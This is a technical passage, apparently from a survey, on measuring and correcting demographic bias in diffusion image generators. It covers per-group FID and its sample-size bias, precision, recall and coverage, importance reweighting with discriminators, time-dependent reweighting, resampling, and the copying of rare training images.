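The obvious remedy is to compare generated men with real men and generated women with real women. In the one-feature example, both models with perfect images would have a distance of 0 in each group, and the flawed model would have a distance of 0.25 in each, regardless of the proportions of men and women.

Scoring each group separately can also reveal problems that correct shares hide. When the shares match the target, only the average divergence within the groups remains, and an average of 1 could be 1 for each of two equal groups, or 0.02 for one and 1.98 for the other. Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, prove that such lopsided models exist for any overall error, however small. They also tested diffusion models trained on FFHQ. After discarding generated images until the gender shares matched a target, they still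 found gaps between men and women of up to 3.2 percentage points in precision, which measures realism, and 7.7 in recall, which measures variety.

The main difficulty with measuring FID for each group is sample size. The usual estimate is biased, typically making small samples look worse. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the worst case this bias grows as $d^2/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of generated images. For 2,048 features, $d^2$ is about 4.2 million. The proof assumes Gaussian features and a perfectly known reference distribution. A rare group also has a small reference sample, which adds error.

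In the running example, 10,000 images from the base model include about 1,000 men, and 10,000 from a debiased model include about 5,000. If FID's bias is proportional to $1/n$, debiasing the model cuts FID's bias to a fifth for the men and nearly doubles it for the women, even if the faces themselves don't change. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of images per group from each model, but even then FID can still rank the models wrongly. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) gives examples in which the worse of two models usually gets the better FID from samples of equal size, and proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

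One correction estimates what FID would be with infinitely many images. Suppose FID is 16 with 500 images and 13 with 1,000. If the bias halves when the sample doubles, it must have fallen from 6 to 3, so the corrected value is 10. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) introduced this approach, fitting a line through several sample sizes. Chen and colleagues show that it leaves a worst-case error of order $d^3/n^2$. Ignoring constants, this is smaller than $d^2/n$ only when the number of images, $n$, exceeds the number of features, $d$, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement for a group with 1,000 images. Their own estimators do better, and one was about as accurate with 10,000 images as the older extrapolation with 50,000. But they tested on whole ImageNet models with at least 10,000 images, far more than most rare groups have.

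KID has an unbiased estimator, which makes it a useful second check. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, compared generators of chest X-rays within combinations of age, sex and race, the rarest of which had only 47 to 92 training images. Across 42 comparisons, the generator that won by FID still won in 41 after they corrected FID for sample size, and in 38 when they used KID instead. The rankings were therefore fairly robust, although the researchers could not tell the methods apart in the most sparsely sampled groups. KID solves only the sample-size problem. It still depends on group shares when computed over all groups together, and the reweighted faces of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues improved it as misleadingly as they improved FID.

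### Precision, recall and copied photographs

FID combines realism and variety in one number. Precision and recall separate them:

$$\text{precision}=\Pr\big(\text{a generated image lies in the region of real images}\big)$$
$$\text{recall}=\Pr\big(\text{a real image lies in the region of generated images}\big)$$

A model that generates a few excellent faces over and over has high precision and low recall. In principle, skewed group shares don't lower either measure. If the base model's images were perfect, it would still generate men only rarely, but it would generate all kinds of men, so both measures would be 100% even against a balanced reference set. They are therefore useful for separating quality from balance, but they can't replace a count of the groups. If one group is harder to generate than the other, the shares still affect the average, so these measures too are best reported by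 group.

The two regions are unknown in practice, so the usual method estimates each one as the union of balls drawn around its images, with each ball reaching to the image's $k$-th nearest neighbour. Where images are sparse the balls are large, so a handful of generated men could appear to cover many real men they hardly resemble. *CADMA* (2026) argues that measures of this type systematically overestimate recall. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) tested them on subsets of real ImageNet photographs and found that they did not respond properly as the subsets became denser. A related measure, coverage, counts how many real images have a generated one nearby. According to *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025), coverage also misses differences in density, because a few generated images can cover a crowded region. *GICDM* (2026) describes how "hubs",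 points that are close to unusually many others, also inflate coverage.

Different measures of variety can rank models in opposite orders. Among the three X-ray generators that Ibrahim and colleagues compared, the one with the highest recall (0.480) had the lowest coverage (0.084). *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* (2025) tested such measures with a series of simple checks, and every measure failed many of them. A small difference in one measure is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

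None of these scores reliably detects copying. A model that memorised the 1,000 photographs of men and reproduced them would do very well on FID, precision and recall if those photographs were also the reference set. Copying is a concern in debiasing because many methods use the few photographs of the rare group more heavily. Using reference photographs that the model did not train on helps only partly, because the copies still look like real men. A better check compares the distance from each generated image to its nearest training photograph with the distances between real photographs. Ibrahim and colleagues report such a measure, called authenticity, but copying in a small group can have little effect on the overall value.

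### Prompts and human judges

For text-to-image models, quality includes how well an image matches its prompt, which is often scored automatically with a model such as CLIP. This score can detect when a bias correction balances the groups but leaves out something the prompt asked for, such as a stethoscope. It doesn't measure realism, and CLIP's gender associations may give an image of a male nurse a lower score than an equally good image of a female nurse.

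More specific classifiers avoid some of this vagueness. The X-ray generator with the best FID was also the best at showing the requested diseases, but it was the least accurate on the requested race, at 94.9% compared with 97.4% and 98.0% for the others. That difference could be due to chance, since Ibrahim and colleagues had only three training runs per method.

Human ratings are the most direct measure of how images look, and they sometimes contradict FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared StyleGAN2 with another face generator, Projected FastGAN, at about the same FID. Projected FastGAN produced many more distorted faces, which is consistent with an earlier study in which people preferred StyleGAN2. But ratings are expensive, and a judge who sees one image at a time can't notice that a model keeps generating the same man.

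Average ratings also depend on group shares. Suppose judges rate images of women 8 out of 10 on average and images of men 6, whichever model generated them. A base model that generates 90% women then averages 7.8, and a debiased model that generates 50% women averages 7.0. Reporting the average for each group separately avoids this problem.

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) point out in *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* that many audits discard refusals, so a system could appear to improve by refusing the prompts it handles badly. They recommend that developers report several outcomes, including refusals, along with the number of samples and the uncertainty.

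### Plotting bias against quality

Most debiasing methods have an adjustable correction strength. One pair of bias and FID scores describes only one strength, so a method that corrects weakly can be hard to compare with one that corrects strongly. In their work on training from biased data, Kim and colleagues varied the strength and plotted bias against FID for each setting. One method is clearly better than another if it has lower FID at every level of bias.

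With their own method, both bias and FID fell as the correction increased from zero to full strength. Some of the improvement in FID follows automatically from better balance, because they measured it against the full unbiased dataset. Plotting FID within each group on the vertical axis would remove most of this overlap between the two measures. Errors in either measure also affect the curve, and each point needs a separate training run if the setting being varied applies during training.

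### Whether fairness has to cost quality

The distribution of a model's images can be written as

$$p(x)=m\,p_M(x)+(1-m)\,p_W(x)$$

where $p_M$ and $p_W$ are the distributions of its images of men and of women. Raising $m$ from 0.1 to 0.5 leaves $p_M$ and $p_W$ alone. In principle, then, there is no trade-off between group shares and quality within a group. Someone could generate 1,000 images with the base model, keep all 100 men and a random 100 of the women, and have a balanced set in which no image has changed. What does get worse is the fit to the original photographs, but only because the user no longer wants their proportions.

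Practical methods can still make images worse for several reasons, including scarce data. Kim and colleagues trained diffusion models only on small unbiased samples of FFHQ. The FID was 12.69 with the smaller sample and 6.22 with one ten times as large. Both samples came from the same distribution, so the difference reflects the amount of data, not the effect of balancing groups. A model trained on the smaller sample plus a much larger set that was 90% female scored 8.59, so by FID alone this biased model would rank above the one trained only on the smaller unbiased sample.

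Estimation can also fail, for instance when a method misjudges which photographs are under-represented and gives some of them far too much weight. Optimisation can change things that the correction was supposed to preserve. In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) fine-tuned an image generator (a normalizing flow, not a diffusion model) to produce six kinds of wild animal equally often. FID rose from 15.9 to 21.0 even though they scored the fine-tuned model against a class-balanced reference set. The fine-tuning, rather than the equal shares, had reduced image quality. About 8% of the images now showed animals outside the wildlife class, and others blended several animals into one.

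The stricter goal of equal quality for every group can involve a trade-off, because all groups share one network of limited capacity. When Vérine and colleagues trained a model to reduce the error of whichever group was doing worst, the gap between men and women in combined precision and recall fell from 2.2 points to 0.3, but recall for the better-performing group also fell, from 91.7% to 86.6%.

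## Reweighting the training images

A diffusion model reproduces the group shares of its training data partly because every photograph counts equally in the loss. Reweighting changes how much each photograph counts. In the running example, each photograph of a man would have a weight of five and each photograph of a woman a weight of a little over one half, so that the two groups have the same total influence. Reweighting doesn't change the photographs or how the finished model generates images.

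### Deriving the weights

Let $p$ be the density of the training photographs and $q$ the density of the images the user wants. Write $\ell_\theta(x_0)$ for the denoising loss of a single photograph, averaged over noise levels and over the noise itself. Ordinary training minimises the average of $\ell_\theta$ over $p$. The user would prefer the average over $q$ but has few photographs from $q$, or none. Multiplying and dividing by $p$ turns one average into the other:

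$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim q}\big[\ell_\theta(x_0)\big]=\int p(x_0)\,\frac{q(x_0)}{p(x_0)}\,\ell_\theta(x_0)\,dx_0=\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p}\big[w(x_0)\,\ell_\theta(x_0)\big],\qquad w(x_0)=\frac{q(x_0)}{p(x_0)}$$

The factor $w$ is the importance weight. Written out in full, the weighted denoising loss is

$$L_w(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,x_t}\Big[\,w(x_0)\,c(t)\,\big\|\,s_\theta(x_t,t)-\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid x_0)\,\big\|^2\Big]$$

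Suppose the men the user wants look like the men in the data, and likewise for the women. Then $q$ and $p$ differ only in their group shares, so each photograph of a man gets weight $0.5/0.1=5$ and each photograph of a woman gets weight $0.5/0.9\approx0.556$. Each man's photograph now counts nine times as much as each woman's. This cancels the ninefold influence that the women's photographs have in ordinary training, so the network learns the score of a balanced collection.

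This result is exact. *Imaginative Generative AI* (2026) proves that training on weighted samples is equivalent to diffusion training on the reweighted data distribution, in a setting where the weights come from an optimisation problem instead of known group shares. The result requires $p$ to be positive wherever $q$ is. If the collection contained no men, no weights could correct for their absence. Ibrahim and colleagues stress this limit for rare combinations of age, sex and race in medical images.

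Some recent work on "weighting" in diffusion training concerns the factor $c(t)$, which weights noise levels rather than images. For example, *Variance-Aware Adaptive Weighting for Diffusion Model Training* (2026) reduces the weight of noise levels far from the batch average to even out the variance of the gradients.

### The cost of unequal weights

Weighting has a statistical price. Suppose someone uses the weighted photographs to estimate an average, such as the average brightness of a balanced collection. If the values have variance $\sigma^2$ and are unrelated to the weights, the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. An ordinary average of $n$ photographs from the balanced population would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

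$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{10{,}000^2}{1{,}000\times 5^2+9{,}000\times 0.556^2}=3{,}600$$

For this purpose, the 10,000 weighted photographs are equivalent to 3,600 from a balanced collection. Survey statisticians call this result Kish's formula, and *balance* (2023), which presents a software package for correcting biased samples, includes a short proof. For two groups and an even target, the effective fraction is $4m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the share of the smaller group. This fraction falls quickly as the smaller group gets rarer. The effective sample would be 6,400 with 20% men, but only 396 with 1%.

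The formula is an approximation. Its derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) assumes that the quantity being estimated is unrelated to the weights, and *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that ignoring any dependence between them may introduce a substantial error. The denoising loss probably depends on the group to some extent, so 3,600 is only a rough guide.

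The figure also describes the whole population rather than each group. Whatever the weights, there are still 1,000 photographs of men, and the model now has to base half of its output on them. Choi and colleagues note that their method makes the groups more balanced but can reduce variety in other features, because the additional images of the rare group come from a small set of examples. Vérine and colleagues accordingly class this kind of reweighting as a method that controls only proportions.

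Large weights also make individual training steps noisier than drawing the rare photographs more often would. Capping the weights reduces the noise but weakens the correction. In the running example, a cap of 2 would give men a weighted share of $2{,}000/7{,}000$, or 29%, and a cap of 1 would give them 17%. *A Generative Framework for Causal Estimation via Importance-Weighted Diffusion Distillation* (2025), which uses importance weights to train a one-step generator for estimating treatment effects, warns that improper clipping can cancel the reweighting and leave an ordinary diffusion loss.

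### Estimating the weights without group labels

Applying the weights of 5 and 0.556 requires a gender label for each photograph. Web collections rarely have such labels, and labelling every attribute that might matter would be expensive. Choi and colleagues avoid labels by training a classifier, the discriminator, to predict whether a photograph came from a small reference set or from the biased training set.

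Let $c(x)$ be the probability the discriminator gives that photograph $x$ came from the reference set. If each training batch contains equal numbers from both sets, Bayes' rule gives the weight for an ideal discriminator:

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

In the running example, with a balanced reference set, a man's photograph has $c=0.5/(0.5+0.1)\approx0.833$, which gives a weight of 5. A woman's has $c=0.5/(0.5+0.9)\approx0.357$, which gives 0.556. These are the correct weights, and the discriminator produces them without gender labels. They come from probabilities that are not close to 0 or 1 for any photograph, and even an ideal discriminator would correctly identify which set a photograph came from only 70% of the time.

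The full procedure has three steps:

1. Train the discriminator on the reference set and the biased set.
2. Give each photograph in the biased set the weight $c/(1-c)$, and each one in the reference set a weight of 1.
3. Train the generator on both sets together with the weighted loss.

Choi and colleagues found that a naive discriminator assigned every photograph to the larger, biased set, so they balanced the batches. They also checked calibration, which requires that about 80% of the photographs with $c=0.8$ come from the reference set. They describe this check as necessary but not sufficient.

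A second check compares the discriminator's loss with that of an ideal discriminator. If the sets differ only in group shares and the groups don't overlap, one can calculate the ideal loss from the shares alone. For a 90/10 set and an evenly split reference set, the ideal cross-entropy is 0.591, and Choi and colleagues measured 0.605. With four groups defined by gender and black hair, the ideal is 0.619 and they measured 0.654. These discriminators were close to ideal, but the reference set in these tests was as large as the biased one.

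The weights were tested on CelebA with BigGAN, a generative adversarial network. When the biased set was 90% women, weighting reduced the L2 distance from the target by 49.3% compared with equal weights, averaged over reference sets from 10% to 100% of the size of the biased set. When it was 80% women, the reduction was 23.9%. Image quality fell slightly. Training on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces, so the biased photographs were still useful for training.

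The experiments also included an alternative in which the generator receives a label for the set each photograph came from, then generates images with the "reference" label. Weighting beat this alternative by 25.0% in the 90/10 case but by only 4.4% with four groups.

### Why the estimated weights can fail

A discriminator can be almost perfectly accurate and still give a poor density ratio. If it assigns a photograph a probability of 0.999 when the right value is 0.999999, its accuracy barely changes, but the weight is a thousand times too small. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments, it appeared when the KL divergence between the two distributions exceeded about 20 nats. An exponential increase in the number of samples reduced the error only linearly.

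In the running example, however, the main problem is probably a small reference set. It can't be the distance between the distributions, because a balanced collection is only 0.51 nats from the 90/10 one. With only a few hundred reference photographs, a flexible network can learn to recognise them individually or by incidental details. It can then tell the two sets apart far more often than the ideal 70% of the time, so almost every photograph in the biased set gets a weight near zero.

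In their work on training from biased data, Kim and colleagues found this failure with real faces. They built a biased set of 40,000 FFHQ photographs, 80% of them of women, and a reference set of 5,000. The correct weights are 0.625 for women and 2.5 for men, but the discriminator gave more than 75% of the biased photographs a weight below 0.01. A model trained with these weights would learn almost entirely from the 5,000 reference photographs.

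Rhodes and colleagues propose estimating the density ratio between two very different distributions in small steps. They mix samples from the two distributions in gradually changing proportions, train a classifier to separate each intermediate collection from the next, and multiply the resulting ratios. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) tackles the same problem with multinomial logistic regression, which separates several distributions at once. Neither paper addresses fairness directly, but the method of Kim and colleagues also makes the two collections harder to tell apart.

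### DALL·E 2 and a deliberately weak classifier

OpenAI had already met the opposite risk, a classifier that is too good, when it trained DALL·E 2. According to its June 2022 account, OpenAI wanted to undo the shift in the training data caused by its filters against violent and sexual images. It trained a classifier to distinguish the unfiltered collection from the filtered one and, citing Choi and colleagues, weighted each remaining image by the ratio of the two probabilities. An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection got a weight of 4.

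OpenAI illustrates reweighting with a set of images that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves two cats for every dog. Doubling the loss of each dog image restores the balance.

The weighting works only if the classifier can recognise dogs but not which dogs the filter removed. If the classifier learned the filter's exact rule, it would give every remaining image the same weight, because the filter kept all of them, and the weighting would have no effect. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier, a linear layer on top of a small CLIP model, which could learn broad categories but not the filter's exact rule.

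The filters changed the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. With the weights applied, the changes shrank to 1% each, in opposite directions. These percentages measure the captions, not the generated images. OpenAI also fine-tuned its filtered model with the weights and reports that it then behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples, but does not give the share of each group in the generated images.

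The reweighting aimed to match the unfiltered collection, not to represent men and women equally, and even the model trained on unfiltered data generated more men than women for "a ceo". For DALL·E 3, OpenAI addressed the cause of the problem by making the filters less selective, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

### Weighting noisy images instead of clean ones

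Kim and colleagues make the discriminator's task harder by adding the noise that diffusion training already uses. This noise blurs the details that a network could use to recognise individual photographs, and it brings the two distributions closer together. They call the method time-dependent importance reweighting because the weight changes with the noise level $t$.

First, they train a discriminator $d(x_t,t)$ on noisy photographs from both sets, at all noise levels. Write $p_t$ for the density of noisy training images and $q_t$ for that of noisy images from the target. The weight is

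$$w_t(x_t)=\frac{q_t(x_t)}{p_t(x_t)}=\frac{d(x_t,t)}{1-d(x_t,t)}$$

The weight of a noisy image is the average of the clean weights over all the photographs that could have produced it. In the running example, a noisy image that is equally likely to come from a man or a woman has a weight of $(5+0.556)/2\approx2.8$. An image of pure noise comes from a man's photograph with probability 0.1, so its weight is $0.1\times5+0.9\times0.556=1$. In the toy case with two Gaussian clouds, the total error of these weights over all noise levels was 39.1% of the error from using the clean weight at every level.

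Putting $w_t$ into the denoising loss is not enough. The network makes one prediction for each noisy image, and multiplying the squared error at that image by a positive number doesn't change which prediction is best. The network would still learn the score of the biased data. (A weight on the clean photograph does change the best prediction, because it changes how much each possible source photograph counts in the average.) Kim and colleagues therefore also change the training target by adding a score correction:

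$$L_{\text{time}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,x_t}\Big[\,c(t)\,w_t(x_t)\,\big\|\,s_\theta(x_t,t)-\nabla\log p(x_t\mid x_0)-\nabla\log w_t(x_t)\,\big\|^2\Big]$$

The correction $\nabla\log w_t$ equals $\nabla\log q_t-\nabla\log p_t$, the target's score minus the data's. It points away from over-represented images and towards under-represented ones.

Their main theorem states that this loss equals ordinary score matching on the target distribution, apart from a constant that training can't change:

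$$L_{\text{time}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t\sim q_t}\Big[\,c(t)\,\big\|\,s_\theta(x_t,t)-\nabla\log q_t(x_t)\,\big\|^2\Big]+\text{constant}$$

The proof uses two facts. First, for a given noisy image, the average of $\nabla\log p(x_t\mid x_0)$ over the possible source photographs is the data's score, $\nabla\log p_t$, so adding the correction gives $\nabla\log q_t$. Second, the weight $w_t$ turns an average over noisy training images into an average over noisy target images, by the same identity that produced the plain weights.

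If the ratios are exact, plain and time-dependent weighting have the same solution. In practice, any difference between them comes from errors in the estimated ratios and how those errors affect training.

In their experiments, Kim and colleagues also train on the reference set. They treat the training data as an equal mixture of the biased and target distributions, which changes the weight to $2d(x_t,t)$. Since $d$ is a probability, no weight can exceed 2. In the running example, the mixture would contain 30% men, and the clean weights would be 1.67 for men and 0.71 for women.

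### Results on small images and faces

The main tests use CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Kim and colleagues made a biased set of 10,000 images in which some classes were much rarer than others, and added reference sets of 500 to 5,000 images. They measured FID between 50,000 generated images and the full, balanced collection.

| Training method | FID, 500 reference images | FID, 2,500 | FID, 5,000 |
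|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set only | 16.47 | 10.77 | 5.19 |
| Both sets, unweighted | 12.99 | 8.45 | 7.35 |
| Both sets, plain weights | 15.79 | 8.19 | 4.28 |
| Both sets, time-dependent weights | 11.51 | 5.59 | 4.06 |

With 500 reference images, plain weighting did worse than no weighting and barely better than discarding the biased set. Many of the images it generated were nearly identical, as expected from a model that learned mostly from 500 examples. With 5,000 reference images, plain weighting came close to the more complicated time-dependent method, whose advantage is thus largest when reference images are scarce.

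The results for faces follow the same pattern. When the biased FFHQ set was 90% women and the reference set had only 500 photographs, FID was 8.59 without weights, 11.68 with plain weights and 8.06 with time-dependent weights. FID alone can't show how much of the improvement came from better proportions.

The CelebA experiment does report group shares. It used all 162,770 training photographs as the biased set and 8,140 as the reference set. The target was 25% for each of four groups, defined by gender and whether the person has black hair. The second-to-last column gives the total variation from that target.

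| | Women, other hair | Men, other hair | Women, black hair | Men, black hair | Total variation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 46.5% | 29.6% | 11.5% | 12.4% | 0.26 | – |
| Unweighted | 42.8% | 30.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 0.23 | 3.55 |
| Plain weights | 34.6% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 0.14 | 2.43 |
| Time-dependent weights | 31.0% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 0.09 | 2.40 |
| Reference set only | 28.0% | 29.8% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 0.08 | 2.82 |

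Time-dependent weighting brought the shares much closer to the target than plain weighting did, with nearly the same FID score. Neither time-dependent weighting nor the model trained only on balanced photographs reached the target, so part of the remaining gap may come from training error or the attribute classifier rather than the weights.

Kim and colleagues then removed each part of the loss in turn. On CIFAR-10 with 500 reference images, FID was 12.99 with neither part, 13.27 with the time-dependent weight alone, 11.62 with the score correction alone and 11.51 with both. With 2,500 reference images, the correction alone (5.43) did slightly better than both together (5.59). Despite its name, the method therefore improves FID mostly through the score correction and little through reweighting. This fits the theory, since a network trained with the weight alone still learns the biased score,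 and the correction alone is enough to reach the target's score.

Training is moderately slower than with plain weighting. A step took 0.34 seconds instead of 0.26, because the program has to compute the discriminator's gradient. Generation is as fast as before, since the discriminator isn't needed once training ends.

There is much less evidence for text-to-image models. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for the prompt "nurse" with about 50 reference images. The model had shown only women in their samples before fine-tuning, and afterward it also generated a male nurse. They don't report the share of images showing each group in this test.

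### Partial correction

Someone who doesn't trust the estimated weights, or doesn't want to give up so much effective sample size, can soften them by raising each weight to a power $\alpha$. An exponent of 0 switches the weighting off, and an exponent of 1 applies it in full. For the running example, with exact weights, the results are:

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Weight for men | Weight for women | Weighted share of men | Effective sample size |
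|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 0.75 | 25% | 8,000 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.56 | 50% | 3,600 |
| 1.5 | 11.18 | 0.41 | 75% | 1,756 |

Halving the exponent reduces the correction from 40 points to 15 but keeps most of the effective sample. Choi and colleagues tried exponents of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with their adversarial networks. An exponent above 1 overcorrects if the weights are right, but it could compensate for a discriminator that produces weights too close to 1.

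In the time-dependent method, the exponent also multiplies the score correction by $\alpha$. On CIFAR-10 with 500 reference images, Kim and colleagues found that plain weighting traded bias against FID almost linearly, with stronger correction reducing bias but making the images worse. The time-dependent method did not show this near-linear trade-off, so the trade-off seems to come largely from bad weights that discard useful images rather than from balance itself.

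### Weights from other sources

Some recent methods do not use a density ratio. *Reweighted Flow Matching via Unbalanced OT for Label-free Long-tailed Generation* (2025) uses optimal transport, a way of matching one distribution to another at the lowest total cost, to calculate a "majority score" for each image. Images with a high score get less weight in training. The method needs no class labels and generated rare classes better than other flow-matching models, but it requires training from scratch.

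A score of this kind can show which images are common, but a user who wants exact proportions, such as half men, still needs group labels or a reference set.

Other weights depend on the model's current loss. FairDiffusion, which Ibrahim and colleagues use as a comparison for medical images, adapts the training loss across demographic groups. *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising* (2026) weights each noisy image by its own loss. One version multiplies an image's gradient by $e^{-m/4}$, where $m$ is the image's current loss, so that images the model predicts badly count for less. This is meant to make training robust, but it may reduce fairness. If the model predicts men's faces less well because the training data contains few of them, the weights would reduce their influence further.

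## Resampling training data and generated images

Weighting makes each man's photograph count nine times as much as each woman's in the loss. Resampling gets the same average effect by drawing each man's photograph nine times as often, without changing the loss. Someone can also resample after training by generating more images than they need and keeping a selection with the desired group shares.

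### Undersampling, oversampling and balanced batches

Undersampling removes photographs from the larger group. In the running example, the user would keep all 1,000 men and a random 1,000 of the women. The photographs kept all appear equally often, but 8,000 go unused. The remaining 2,000 give a less precise estimate of an average over a balanced population than the full weighted collection, whose effective sample size is 3,600.

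Oversampling keeps every photograph and repeats those of the smaller group. One pass through the data would include each woman's photograph once and each man's nine times, for a total of 18,000 draws. More often, the program draws photographs at random with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their importance weights. Each man's photograph has a probability of 5 in 10,000 and each woman's 0.556 in 10,000, so on average half of the draws are photographs of men.

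The model trains on small batches of photographs. Random draws balance these batches only on average, so a batch of 100 would usually contain between 40 and 60 men. Group-balanced batches remove this variation by taking exactly 50 photographs from each group.

### The same average gradient with different noise

At each training step, the program adjusts the network using the gradient of the loss. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for photograph $i$, $w_i$ its importance weight and $n$ the number of photographs. Weighting draws every photograph with probability $1/n$ and multiplies its gradient by $w_i$. Resampling draws photograph $i$ with probability $w_i/n$ and doesn't multiply anything. The average gradient is the same:

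$$\sum_i \frac{1}{n}\,\big(w_i\,g_i\big)=\sum_i \frac{w_i}{n}\,g_i$$

The noise around that average is different. It depends on the average squared size of a step, which is

$$\text{weighting: }\;\frac1n\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2\qquad\qquad \text{resampling: }\;\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\|g_i\|^2$$

Let $G_M$ and $G_W$ be the average squared gradients of the men's and women's photographs. In the running example, the overall average squared gradient is $2.5\,G_M+0.278\,G_W$ with weighting and $0.5\,G_M+0.5\,G_W$ with resampling. If the two groups have equally large gradients, the weighted figure is 2.78 times as large. With only 1% men, it would be about 25 times as large. In the running example, weighting is less noisy only if the women's average squared gradient is more than nine times the men's, which seems unlikely for faces.

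An, Ying and Zhu (2020) argue in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* that this noise can change where training ends up. Their example is a model with one parameter that can settle at −1, which suits group 1, or at +1, which suits group 2. Group 2 makes up only 10% of the data but 60% of the population, so +1 is the better answer.

With weighting, each example from group 2 has a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, each step is three times the distance to +1, so the parameter lands twice as far away on the other side. Starting from 1.1, successive draws from group 2 move it to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2. At −2.2, the parameter is in the region where only group 1 affects it, and it settles at −1. With resampling, the weight is 1 and each draw from group 2 halves the distance to +1.

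A smaller learning rate would prevent the overshooting. An and colleagues derive stability conditions that limit the rate to at most 1/3 with weighting and 2 with resampling. But a low rate doesn't remove the problem for every loss. In a second example, with a learning rate of 0.12, the noise still moved the weighted model from the better resting point to the worse one.

They also compared the methods on real data, averaging over ten runs:

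| Task | No correction | Weighting | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which bank customers sign up (area under the ROC curve, higher is better) | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.952 |
| Predicting house prices (mean squared error, lower is better) | 103,860 | 90,436 to 93,567 | 79,679 |

The range for house prices covers three settings of the weights. In both tasks, resampling meant oversampling the smaller group, because undersampling would have discarded useful information. A third experiment, in reinforcement learning, estimated the value of one policy from data collected under another. Weighting did worse the more the two policies differed, while the performance of resampling barely changed.

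None of these experiments involved a diffusion model. The toy examples also use one data point per step, whereas diffusion training averages over a batch, which reduces the noise of both methods. The ratio of 2.78 would remain, but it matters less when both methods have little noise. The results are a good reason to prefer resampling when the weights are very unequal, but they don't show that it produces better images.

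### Copying the rare photographs

The best-known test of resampling in diffusion models had the opposite result. In *Class-Balancing Diffusion Models*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on CIFAR100-LT, a long-tailed version of a 100-class image collection, meaning that many of its classes are rare. The largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. Standard training gave an FID of 7.38 against the balanced collection. Drawing all classes equally often raised FID to 10.50. Drawing each class in proportion to the square root of its frequency, a milder form of resampling that would give 25% men in the running example, raised it to 9.72. Recall fell from 0.52 to 0.49 and 0.47, so the images also became less varied.

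Qin and colleagues' model takes the class as an input, so a user can request equal numbers of images from every class regardless of the proportions in the training data. Resampling could therefore help only by improving the images of rare classes. In the running example, the model has no gender input, so resampling also changes each gender's share of the generated images. The data in Qin and colleagues' test were also more imbalanced than in the running example. The smallest class had only five images, so equalizing the class frequencies meant drawing each of those images 100 times as often as an image from the largest class.

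Memorisation is a likely cause of the damage. If training on the 10,000 faces takes a million draws, the network trains on each photograph about 100 times without correction. Oversampling raises this to 500 times for each man's photograph and lowers it to 56 for each woman's. The noise added to a photograph differs every time, which helps a little, but the face is the same.

In theory, the danger is even greater than those numbers show. The denoising loss is an average over the 10,000 photographs, so a network that minimised it perfectly would learn only their score, and generating images with that score would always reproduce one of the photographs. Real networks generate new faces because they don't minimise the loss perfectly, but repeated training on a few photographs brings them closer to that minimum. Weighting carries a similar risk because the network still minimises the same average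 loss. Undersampling avoids the unequal repetition but leaves fewer photographs to learn from.

OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 2 copied some of its training images. The copied images tended to have many near-duplicates in the training data, and after OpenAI removed near-duplicates, its tests found no more copies. Oversampling does the reverse by adding exact duplicates.

The evidence from long-tailed data is more visual. Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model*, state that sampling with replacement worsens overfitting on rare classes. They also observed that a standard model's images of a rare class cluster around its few training images. Qin and colleagues saw a similar pattern without oversampling. Their standard model's images of one rare class closely resembled the training images, and with strong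 guidance its images of another class overlapped almost exactly with a single training image. Scarcity alone can therefore cause copying, but it is unclear how much oversampling adds, because neither paper reports the number of copies with and without it.

### Letting rare groups borrow from common ones

Since repeating a few images adds no information about a rare class, later methods try to use information from the common classes instead. The method that Qin and colleagues proposed adds a second term to the loss. At each step, the network predicts the noise in an image $x_t$ twice, once with its true class $y$ and once with a random class $y'$. The main part of the extra term penalises the difference:

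$$L_r=\tau\,t\,\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,y')\big\|^2$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction, $t$ is the noise level and $\tau$ is a small constant, 0.001 by default. The penalty grows with $t$, so it mostly affects the noisiest images, in which only coarse structure remains and classes have most in common. If the gradient passed through both predictions, the network could shrink the penalty by ignoring the class, so training holds one prediction fixed while it adjusts the other.

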